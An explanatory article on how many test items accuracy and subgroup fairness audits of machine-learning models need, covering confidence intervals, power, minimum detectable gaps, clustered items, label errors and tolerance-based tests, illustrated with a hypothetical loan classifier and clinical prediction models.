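# How many test items an accuracy or subgroup fairness audit of a model needs

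## What does an audit estimate, and how can chance mislead it?

An audit of a machine-learning model checks how well the model works, and for whom. The auditor runs the model on a finite set of test items, each a case with its correct label, compares the outputs with those labels and draws a conclusion about untested cases. An accuracy audit estimates the share of cases the model gets right. A subgroup fairness audit compares the model's performance between groups of people, so each item also needs a record of the person's group. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes earlier findings of such differences in face recognition, hiring and the prediction of reoffending.

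A hypothetical lender uses a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, to predict which loan applicants will repay. An auditor tests it on 100 past cases, 50 from each of two groups, A and B. The classifier is right on 47 of the 50 cases in group A (94%) and 43 of the 50 in group B (86%). Its measured accuracy is 90% overall, and the measured gap between the groups is 8 percentage points. The auditor must then decide whether the classifier is worse for group B.

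### From the items to the population

For those 100 people the answer is yes, and no statistics are necessary. But the lender will use the classifier on next year's applicants, and they are the target population, the people about whom the auditor wants to know something. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, advise auditors to define this population before they calculate anything, because it determines what a representative sample would be. Suppose for now that chance alone picked the 50 people from each group, and that half of all applicants belong to each. (If only a tenth belonged to group B, the same results would point to an overall accuracy of about 93%, not 90%.)

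The same percentage can describe a model's performance on the test items and estimate its performance on the population they represent, so the two are easy to confuse. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because they include chance variation in which questions got into the test. Two language models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Only generalized accuracy is of much use to an auditor concerned with future applicants.

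### What there is to compare

Accuracy lumps together two different mistakes. The lender can refuse someone who would have repaid, or lend to someone who defaults. A confusion matrix keeps them apart by sorting the items by true outcome and prediction. With "will repay" as the positive class, the lender's results might look like this:

| | A: repaid | A: defaulted | B: repaid | B: defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
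| Predicted to repay | 19 true positives | 2 false positives | 15 true positives | 2 false positives |
| Predicted to default | 1 false negative | 28 true negatives | 5 false negatives | 28 true negatives |

In each group, 20 of the 50 people repaid, so the base rate is 40%. The base rate is the share of items whose true label is positive. The usual performance measures are all fractions calculated from these counts.

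| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct predictions ÷ all items | 47/50 = 94% | 43/50 = 86% |
| Selection rate | positive predictions ÷ all items | 21/50 = 42% | 17/50 = 34% |
| True positive rate | true positives ÷ all who repaid | 19/20 = 95% | 15/20 = 75% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all who defaulted | 2/30 = 7% | 2/30 = 7% |
| Positive predictive value | true positives ÷ positive predictions | 19/21 = 90% | 15/17 = 88% |

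Each fairness criterion requires one or more of these measures to be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a perfect predictor would violate it wherever the groups' base rates differ, and that a lender could satisfy it by accepting good payers from one group and bad ones from the other. They propose equalized odds instead, which requires that the prediction not depend on group among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Their weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018)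 also lists equal accuracy and equal predictive values as fairness criteria.

In the lender's data, the whole 8-point accuracy gap comes from four extra good payers the classifier turned down in group B. The measured gap in true positive rates is 20 points, and the gap in false positive rates is zero. Statistics can't determine which gap matters, because that depends on who bears the harm.

All these criteria describe populations. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside because outcome, prediction and group each have two values, which leaves only eight numbers to estimate, and they argue that these can be estimated very accurately with reasonable balance. That is reasonable in a paper about definitions, but an auditor with 20 good payers in each group can't ignore sampling error.

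### How far chance moves the numbers

Draw another 100 applicants, and the same classifier might get 87 right, or 93. The standard error measures how much a result typically moves from one random sample to the next. For a proportion p measured on n independent items it is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which for the lender is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing this figure beside every score. Multiply it by 1.96 and the result is the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval: 90% plus or minus 5.9 points, so from about 84% to 96%.

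The "95%" describes the method. If many auditors drew their own samples and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy, provided every assumption held. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true accuracy, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Such misreadings are widespread, even among people with advanced training, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies.

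With small samples, these 95% intervals tend to contain the true accuracy less than 95% of the time, because the formula relies on the bell curve. It can also give impossible values, as in group A's interval of 87.4% to 100.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which cannot extend below 0% or above 100%. The Wilson interval is 83.8% to 97.9% for group A and 82.6% to 94.5% for the whole sample.

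Now the gap. The standard errors are 3.4 points for group A and 4.9 for group B. To combine them, square each, add the squares and take the root, which gives 5.9 points. The 95% interval for the gap is therefore 8 plus or minus 11.7 points: anything from group B doing 4 points better to group B doing 20 points worse. Zero is comfortably inside. *The 8-point gap is compatible with no gap at all.*

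Shuffling the errors at random leads to the same conclusion without relying on the bell curve. If the classifier's ten errors were randomly assigned among 100 items, 50 in each group, they would split seven to three or more unevenly, in either direction, about 32% of the time. A split that happens so often by chance is not enough evidence to accuse a lender of discrimination.

Statisticians would call that 32% a P value: the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no gap and the other assumptions held. The significance level is the cut-off that the auditor fixes in advance, usually 5%, and it is the allowed chance of declaring a gap when there is none. (The bell-curve version of the test gives a P value of about 18% here. With counts this small the two methods disagree a good deal, though not about the verdict.)

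But the interval also includes a gap of 15 points, which would be serious. A result above the cut-off does not show that there is no gap, and Greenland and colleagues list that reading as a common misinterpretation. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audit methods for clinical risk models, gives three possible explanations for a clean audit, all of which produce the same output. There may be no disparity, the diagnostic may have targeted the wrong features, or the group may have been too small for the test to detect a disparity.

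An audit's power is the chance that it detects a gap of a given size when the gap exists. Suppose the classifier's true accuracies are 94% for one group and 86% for the other. An audit with 50 items per group, at the 5% significance level, would detect this 8-point gap only about 27% of the time. Audits that did detect it would exaggerate it, because with so few items a measured gap has to reach about 12 points to count as significant.

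More items raise power quickly. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers planted a 15-point gap in test data. A statistical procedure certified the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120.

The same calculation in reverse gives the minimum detectable gap, the smallest gap that an audit of a given size would detect with the chosen power. For the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level, it is about 2.8 standard errors of the gap, or roughly 17 points here. It is closer to 20 points if group A stays at 94% and group B falls, because proportions closer to one half vary more. The lender's audit could therefore reliably detect only a large disparity.

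Even with 80% power, two audits of the same unfair model can disagree by chance. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies each have 80% power and the effect is real, there is a 32% chance that one finds it and the other doesn't.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own product, treats power of at least 80% as sufficient to support a conclusion of no meaningful disparity, and calls results with lower power inconclusive. This is much better than treating every non-significant result as a pass. Greenland and colleagues would still object, because a non-significant result from a high-powered test can fit a real effect better than it fits no effect. They would look at the confidence interval instead, and they seem right. If the interval for the gap lies wholly below the smallest gap that matters,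 the auditor has evidence of adequate fairness. If the interval extends both below and above that threshold, the result is inconclusive.

*Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports 60 pass-fail audit verdicts against a threshold of 0.05. For 17 of them, the 95% interval contained the threshold, so sampling error alone left the result unsettled. Running the same models under different numerical settings flipped 6 of those 17 verdicts and none of the other 43.

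### Errors that more items do not reduce

Everything so far concerns sampling error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. The calculations above assume that there is no bias, which is error that pushes every sample in the same direction and does not shrink with more items.

Wrong labels can also mislead an audit. Suppose a classifier is exactly 90% accurate in both groups, and group A's labels are all correct, but one in ten of group B's labels is wrong at random. The auditor will mark a prediction for group B as correct when the prediction and label are both right (0.9 × 0.9) or both wrong (0.1 × 0.1), which comes to 82%. The label errors alone therefore create an apparent 8-point gap. With 5,000 items per group, the auditor would report an interval of about 6.6 to 9.4 points, which excludes zero even though the true gap is zero. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors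 on model disparity metrics* (2023) states that label error in the test data makes a fairness audit's results unreliable. Singh and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which the auditor's labels are accurate but define the outcome differently from the way the model's developer or user does.

An unrepresentative sample is the other main source, and the lender almost certainly has one. It knows repayment outcomes only for people it lent to. The applicants it refused have no label, so they cannot be test items, but next year's applicants will include many like them. Adding another thousand past borrowers would make the estimate for past borrowers more precise, but the sample would still leave out refused applicants. For such cases, Singh and colleagues advise stating the conclusion in terms of the population the auditor sampled.

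Nonrandom selection can cause very large errors, even in a big sample. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with the official vaccination records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents who were not randomly selected, overstated uptake by 37 percentage points on average. A designed survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14 points. The larger survey would also have had narrower confidence intervals.

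### The choices that set the number

Once the labels and the sample are sound, four choices determine how many items an audit needs. The first is the measure, since a gap in true positive rates is calculated from different items than a gap in accuracy. The second is the smallest gap that matters, which is a judgment about harm. Singh and colleagues measure this gap from a tolerance, the unfairness the auditor is prepared to accept, and suggest looking at how unfair the process was before the model was introduced. The third is the significance level, which limits the risk of a false finding of unfairness, and the fourth is the power to detect a gap that matters. If the audit only estimates accuracy, there is no gap to detect, so a margin of error and a confidence level replace the last three choices. The formulas also need a rough guess at the model's performance in each group, which the auditor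 can take from an earlier audit or a small pilot.

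## How many items does it take to estimate accuracy?

The classifier's estimated accuracy on the lender's 100 items is 90%, plus or minus 5.9 points. An auditor who needs a more precise estimate can choose an acceptable margin of error and use the same formula to solve for the number of items.

Score each item 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. If the true accuracy is p, the variance of a single score (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the familiar standard error. The margin of error E is z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, as before, and 2.58 for 99%. Setting E = z√(p(1 − p)/n) and solving for n gives

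n = z²p(1 − p)/E².

For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 5 points, that is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1/0.05² = 138.3, so 139 items. The same sum for other cases, at 95% confidence:

| True accuracy | ±5 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| 80% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 90% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 95% | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |
| 99% | 16 | 96 | 381 |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items, and going from 5 points to 1 takes 25 times as many. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives an example for language models that developers have shrunk to reduce running costs. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the median requirement was 962 items for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% has a smaller effect, adding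 about 73% to any number in the table.

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, generally suggest a 95% confidence interval no more than 10 percentage points wide, which is a margin of error of 5 points either way, though they call the choice subjective. That margin would be far too wide for a lender choosing between classifiers that are 90% and 92% accurate.

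The bottom row of the table looks like a bargain, but a margin of 5 points says almost nothing about a model that errs once in a hundred cases. For very accurate models it makes more sense to think about the error rate. Estimating a 10% error rate to within a fifth of itself, which is 2 points, takes 865 items. Estimating a 1% error rate to within a fifth of itself takes about 9,500. (The bottom row also breaks the formula, for reasons that come up below.)

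A wrong guess at p has a limited effect on the margin of error. If an auditor plans for 90% accuracy and collects 865 items, but the accuracy turns out to be 85%, the margin is 2.4 points instead of 2. An auditor who has no estimate of p can plan for 50%, which requires the most items because p(1 − p) is largest there.

### A guarantee for any accuracy

Some auditors want a promise that doesn't depend on a guess or on the bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, supplies one. If the items are independent, the chance that the measured accuracy misses the true accuracy by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), whatever the true accuracy and however few the items. Call the chance of a miss that the auditor will tolerate δ, and the requirement becomes

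n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this gives 18,445 items, more than five times the 3,458 in the table for a 90% accurate model.

Only part of the difference comes from not knowing the accuracy. Planning for the worst case, an accuracy of 50%, already covers that and takes 9,604 items. The rest arises because Hoeffding's inequality requires more items than necessary. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of correct answers, provides an equally firm guarantee with about 9,700 items. There seems to be little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for an ordinary audit in which every answer is right or wrong.

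Partial credit is a better reason to pay. If graders can award an answer 0.3 or 0.7, the binomial distribution no longer applies, but Hoeffding's bound holds for any score between 0 and 1. The bound is also convenient when a mistake would be very costly, because δ sits inside a logarithm. Cutting the tolerated chance of a miss from one in 20 to one in 10,000 multiplies the items by only 2.7. (The same logarithm matters when an auditor tests many models on the same items.)

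An auditor has reason to want some guarantee of this kind, exact or otherwise, when the model's owner is hostile. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, consider owners who may submit any model they like to pass the audit. The auditor can hardly base the audit plan on the accuracy such an owner claims.

Whether 18,445 items is a lot depends on how much time and money each label takes. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) built a system that tests each new version of a model before accepting it. For an error of 1 point and 99.99% reliability, a one-sided form of Hoeffding's bound required more than 46,000 labels. They estimated that two to four engineers could label 30,000 to 60,000 items in a day, at two seconds each. By contrast, Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD,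 a set of 510 legal contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million. At that rate, labeling 18,445 contracts would cost about $72 million.

Renggli and colleagues also found a way to use far fewer items when accuracy is high. The auditor first estimates a rough lower limit on the accuracy, then applies Bennett's inequality, which gives a tighter bound when the variance is low. If the auditor already knows that the error rate is at most 10%, the requirement falls from 18,445 items to about 7,600, plus any items used for the rough estimate.

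### Showing that a model clears a threshold

A regulator or a customer may only need to know whether a model's accuracy exceeds some minimum, say 90%. The auditor then assumes that the accuracy is at most 90% and tests whether the results are good enough to reject that assumption. The number of items needed depends mostly on how far the model's true accuracy is above 90%.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives the formula for testing a proportion of defective products, and it works just as well for wrong answers. For a threshold p₀ and a true accuracy p₁,

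n = ((z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀))².

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% significance level. This is smaller than the two-sided value of 1.96 because only a surprisingly good result counts, so the whole 5% sits on one side. z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. If the model is really 92% accurate, the formula gives 1,303 items. NIST also reports a correction for counts being whole numbers, which adds one divided by the difference, or 50 items here.

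With 1,303 items, the pass mark is about 91.4%. A model that scores 91% fails, even though its score is above 90%, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% would reach 91% fairly often by luck.

| True accuracy | Items to show that it exceeds 90% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 184 |
| 92% | 1,303 |
| 91% | 5,393 |

So improving a model is often the easiest way to certify it. A model that is exactly 90% accurate has a 5% chance of passing, however many items the test uses.

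Choosing the number of items by margin of error alone would be a mistake here because, unlike the threshold formula, the margin doesn't account for power. For a model that is 92% accurate, 707 items give a margin of 2 points, which equals the gap between 92% and 90%. With that many items, the model would pass a test of whether its accuracy exceeds 90% only about 56% of the time.

The burden of proof also matters. If the auditor passes every model unless the results show that its accuracy is below 90%, a model whose true accuracy is 88% would pass a 100-item audit about 78% of the time. Its chances improve as the number of items falls, so the model's owner has a reason to want a small audit. Under the stricter rule, which passes a model only if the results show that its accuracy is at least 90%, a small audit mostly hurts good models. That is a better incentive, because their owners have a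 reason to want a larger audit.

When the accuracy threshold is very high, the auditor can require a perfect score. If a model makes no errors on n items, then with 95% confidence its error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses this to limit how often a detector of AI-written text flags human writing. Showing that this rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 human documents with no false alerts.

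For a threshold of 99% accuracy, 299 items are enough if the model answers all of them correctly. This audit is small but strict, since a model that is 99.5% accurate would answer all 299 correctly only 22% of the time. The auditor has to set the number of items in advance. An auditor who keeps testing and stops when the results look good needs a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

### Where the bell curve fails

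If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the usual formula puts its accuracy at 100%, plus or minus zero, because p(1 − p) is zero when the measured accuracy p is 1. Bowyer and colleagues show intervals shrinking to zero width in this way on a real 20-question test of how well language models use software tools. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the results, has the same problem because every resample of 20 correct answers is also all correct.

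The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating a separate standard error for each possible true accuracy. It includes every accuracy that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured score. At a true accuracy of 83.9%, the standard error for 20 items is 8.2 points, so a score of 100% is 1.96 standard errors away. The Wilson interval for a score of 100% on 20 items therefore runs from 83.9% to 100%.

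Exact intervals, also called Clopper-Pearson intervals, do not use the bell curve. The lower limit is the accuracy at which the observed score or a higher one would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 20 correct answers out of 20, that is 83.2%, because 0.832 to the power of 20 is about 0.025. An exact interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time for any number of items. It is usually wider than it needs to be, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals. An auditor who must be able to defend the 95% in a dispute might still choose the exact interval.

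By one NIST criterion, the ordinary formula is safe when you can expect at least 5 right and 5 wrong answers. That takes 50 items for a model that is 90% accurate and 500 for one that is 99% accurate, so every number in the bottom row of the first table is too small.

The criterion is too lenient for confidence intervals, though. At its minimum, with 50 items and a true accuracy of 90%, the ordinary 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 88% of the time, compared with 97% for the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues argue against looking for a safe number of items. The better methods are just as easy to run and do no worse on large samples, so an auditor might as well always use them.

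The choice of interval hardly matters for planning when the required sample is in the hundreds. Whittle and colleagues repeated their calculations with the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data. For a clinical model with an accuracy of 51% and a margin of 5 points, the required sample fell from 385 patients to 384.

### Items that come in clusters

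Everything above treats each item as a separate draw, but test items often come in batches, such as several questions about one passage, many patients from one hospital, or ten variations on one exam question. A model tends to get items in the same batch right or wrong together, so each extra item from a batch adds less information than an item from outside it would.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if items in the same cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always get the same result. With m items in each cluster, every item shares some of its luck with m − 1 others, and the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor called the design effect:

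1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Clustering multiplies the number of items needed by this factor. Suppose the lender's auditor wants a margin of 2 points and samples 20 past loans from each branch, and results within a branch have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the auditor needs 1,687 loans instead of 865, which means 85 branches. Taking more loans from each branch helps less than visiting more branches. With 100 loans per branch, the design effect would be 5.95, and the audit would need over 5,000 loans.

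Even a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the number of items the audit needs, and real correlations can be much larger. Miller compared standard errors with and without allowing for clusters on three language-model tests. Allowing for clusters multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test, by 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, and by 3.05 on DROP, another reading test. The number of items needed is proportional to the square of this ratio, so DROP needs about nine times as many questions as the simple formula gives.

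*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures the effect of neglecting this, using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates, with many variants of each. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much one model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 different templates and 9.2 points with 10 templates and 10 variants of each. With 10 templates, the ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide as with 100, but they contained the model's true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so the design effect was 7.7 and the 100 problems from 10 templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

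The correlation was much lower for coding tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, which takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks drawn from just two projects were only as informative as about 26 drawn at random. Nobody could have predicted from the descriptions of the two benchmarks that one correlation would be about twenty times the other.

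The auditor therefore needs an estimate of ρ, preferably from data outside the audit, because a few clusters contain very little information about how clusters differ. When Qiu resampled whole templates from the evaluated set, intervals from 10 templates contained the true score 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary intervals by a factor estimated beforehand from problems outside the test brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the clustered designs. For SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier systems predicted the extra spread for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the standard correction for clusters also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few items, and only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters got the coverage right.

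### Why 100 events is a poor rule

Doctors use prediction models to decide on treatment, so medical researchers have worried about these questions for longer than researchers in most fields. Before relying on a model, they test it on patients whose data were not used to develop it, which is called external validation. Many of these studies have been very small. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) describes one that tested a model for predicting deaths after chest surgery on 155 patients, of whom eight died. In another study, only one patient had the outcome the model was meant to predict, and the study reported perfect discrimination with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

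To find a minimum sample size, Collins and colleagues drew thousands of samples of different sizes from the records of over 2 million British patients and checked how six existing models appeared to perform in each. They recommended at least 100 events (patients who have the outcome the model predicts), and ideally 200 or more. At the time, just under half of validation studies had fewer than 100.

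In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), including Collins, treat the rule as no more than a starting point because the right number depends on the model and the patients. Two studies with 100 events each can differ a lot in precision if one model gives nearly everyone a similar risk and the other spreads its predictions widely. A fixed rule will sometimes produce a study that is too small and sometimes waste money on unnecessary patients.

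Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, had already tested this in simulations. They varied how common the outcome was and how widely the predictions were spread, and both changed the precision at a given number of events. Even 200 events often gave imprecise estimates of calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. (Among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the outcome.)

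Riley and colleagues propose repeating the margin-of-error calculation from the start of this section for each measure that matters. The researcher picks a target width for each confidence interval and supplies the expected performance and the expected spread of predictions, usually from the study that developed the model. The researcher then calculates a sample size for each measure and uses the largest.

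Their worked example is a model that predicts which adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as about 43% did. Estimating the ratio of observed to expected events required 423 patients. Estimating the c statistic, the chance that a patient who deteriorates had a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't, required 347. Estimating the calibration slope, which shows whether the predictions are too extreme, required 949. The study needs the largest of these samples, 949 patients, with about 408 events. Under the rule of 100 events, 233 patients would have been enough. In simulations of studies that small, the observed risk for patients with the same predicted risk typically varied by 20 to 25 percentage points between studies, compared with 5 to 15 points for studies of 949.

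A larger sample isn't always worth collecting. Narrowing the target for the calibration slope from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the requirement to 2,137 patients but made the calibration curves only slightly more stable. Riley and colleagues thought such an increase difficult to justify. They do advise recruiting extra people to replace those with missing data. If 5% of records will be incomplete, a study that needs 949 patients with complete records has to recruit 999.

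Estimating accuracy takes fewer items than estimating many other measures. For the same COVID-19 model, Whittle and colleagues calculated that accuracy needed 385 patients, while the negative predictive value, the share of negative predictions that are correct, needed 933 for an interval of the same width. An audit sized for accuracy may therefore be too small to estimate other measures as precisely.

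## How many items does it take to detect a gap between two groups?

To compare two groups, an auditor measures two accuracies, each with its own sampling error, and subtracts one from the other. If the measured accuracy is off by a in group A and by b in group B, the measured gap is off by a − b, and the square of that is a² + b² − 2ab. When the auditor samples the groups independently, the errors a and b are unrelated, so the last term averages out to zero. The variance of the gap is therefore the sum of the two variances. With n items in each group and true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the gap is

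√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

Suppose the lender's classifier is 90% accurate for both groups and the auditor wants to estimate the gap to within 5 points. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to 5 points gives 277 items per group, or 554 in total. Estimating a single accuracy of 90% to the same margin took 139 items. Estimating the gap takes four times as many because the variance doubles and there are two groups to sample.

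### Adding power

As with accuracy thresholds, the margin of error doesn't account for power. If the true gap equals the margin (1.96 standard errors), the measured gap falls below the significance cut-off half the time.

For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, because a result on the bell curve lands more than 0.84 standard errors below its average 20% of the time. The gap d must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of items in each group gives

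n = (z₁ + z₂)²(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/d²,

where z₁ = 1.96 sets the significance level and z₂ = 0.84 sets the power.

If the classifier is 90% accurate for group A and 85% for group B, the variances of a single score are 0.09 and 0.1275, which add up to 0.2175. The audit needs 2.80² × 0.2175/0.05², or 683 items per group and 1,366 in total. That is about ten times the 139 items needed to estimate one accuracy. Comparing two groups multiplies the number of items by four, and the power requirement multiplies it by two. The rest of the increase comes from group B's lower accuracy, which makes its scores more variable.

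| Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Items per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 197 |
| 90% | 85% | 683 |
| 90% | 88% | 3,839 |
| 90% | 89% | 14,749 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it, as Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) point out in *Statistical primer*, a guide for surgeons planning clinical studies. A gap of 2 points therefore takes about 3,840 items per group, which is more than many audits have. The number also depends on the level of accuracy. A 5-point gap takes 266 items per group if the accuracies are 98% and 93%, but 1,374 if they are 70% and 65%.

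Hickey and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which calculates the significance term as if both groups had the average accuracy, since the test assumes no gap. It gives 686 items per group instead of 683. A wrong guess about accuracy changes the number needed much more. If the classifier is actually 85% and 80% accurate on the two groups, 683 items per group give only 68% power, and reaching 80% power takes 903. When in doubt, Hickey and colleagues advise calculating the sample size for several plausible scenarios and using the largest.

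These numbers assume independent items and groups of equal size. If items are clustered, the numbers must be multiplied by the design effect. Unequal groups or measures other than accuracy usually raise them further.

Auditors sometimes skip the calculation and check whether the two groups' confidence intervals overlap, which misses real gaps. With 500 items per group and measured accuracies of 90% and 85%, the 95% intervals are 87.4% to 92.6% and 81.9% to 88.1%, which overlap. But the gap is 2.4 standard errors from zero, and its P value is under 2%. The overlap check in effect adds the two margins of error, but the correct margin of error for the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller.

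### What an existing dataset can detect

Often the items already exist and the auditor can't get more. The formula then works in reverse, and the minimum detectable gap is

2.80 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

Group B's accuracy depends on the gap, so the auditor has to find the gap at which both sides agree, by trial and error or with a little algebra. If group A's accuracy is 90% and group B's is lower, the results are:

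| Items per group | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14.7 points |
| 200 | 9.9 points |
| 500 | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 5,000 | 1.7 points |

The auditor can also calculate the power to detect a gap that matters. With 200 items per group, an audit would detect a difference between 90% and 85% only about a third of the time.

The minimum detectable gap helps explain which gaps an audit finds. Roy and colleagues divided synthetic patients into groups in 15 ways and audited predictions for 16 diseases. For each division, they counted the diseases with a significant gap in error rates. This count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable gap raised the correlation to 0.78. So which gaps an audit finds significant depends partly on how much data it has for each group.

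### A tolerance for small gaps

A very small gap may not matter, so Singh and colleagues call a model unfair only if they can reject the hypothesis that the gap is no larger than the tolerance, t.

With a tolerance of t, d − t replaces d in the formula. If the accuracies are 90% and 85% and the tolerance is 2 points, the auditor has to distinguish a 5-point gap from a 2-point gap, and the number of items needed per group rises from 683 to 1,897.

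Singh and colleagues test for a gap in one direction only, assuming that the auditor knows in advance which group is likely to be worse off. Such a test would normally set z₁ to 1.645, as in the test of an accuracy threshold, but their formula uses the two-sided value of 1.96. A model whose gap exactly equals the tolerance therefore has a 2.5% chance of failing, rather than the 5% the auditor meant to allow.

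This is conservative because it protects the model's owner, but it requires more items. With no tolerance, the one-sided value of 1.645 would require 538 items per group instead of 683. With a tolerance of 2 points, it would require 1,495 instead of 1,897. In the paper's example, a model predicts a high income for 44% of white people and 35% of Black people, and by the paper's calculation, detecting this difference takes 855 items in total. The one-sided value would cut that to about 670.

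The smaller number is valid only if the auditor decides which group to test for worse results before seeing the data. An auditor who chooses the group that did worse after seeing the data would have a 10% chance of a false finding when there is no gap. If either group might be worse off, 1.96 is the correct value and the figure of 683 applies.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) does use the one-sided value. It compares a group with a target, such as the overall average, but the logic is the same. In large samples, an auditor using its test wrongly declares a violation 5% of the time when the gap equals the tolerance, and almost never when the gap is smaller. The test also gives a lower confidence limit for the gap. If the limit is above the tolerance, the auditor can certify a violation. If it is between zero and the tolerance, the auditor has shown that a gap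 exists but not that it is too large.

For early warnings, where missing a harmful gap may be worse than a false alarm, Tang and colleagues propose methods that are deliberately more likely to flag a model close to the tolerance. Raising the significance level is a cruder way to get a similar effect. A one-sided test at the 20% level needs only 247 items per group to detect the 5-point gap, and the auditor could then test the flagged models properly on new items.

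A simpler rule is to compare the measured gap with the tolerance and ignore sampling error, but then a tiny change can flip the verdict. In *Same Model, Different People*, changing only how the hardware did its arithmetic moved one measured gap from 0.04999 to 0.0501, just over the tolerance of 0.05.

### Showing that a gap is small

As the lender's first audit showed, a non-significant result is not evidence of fairness. If a classifier is 90% accurate for one group and 85% accurate for the other, an audit with 100 items per group would give a non-significant result about 81% of the time. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

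With enough items, a test for any gap at all will flag trivial gaps, according to Huang and Hooker (2026) in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. With 100,000 items per group, it would flag a difference between 90% and 89.5% accuracy about 96% of the time.

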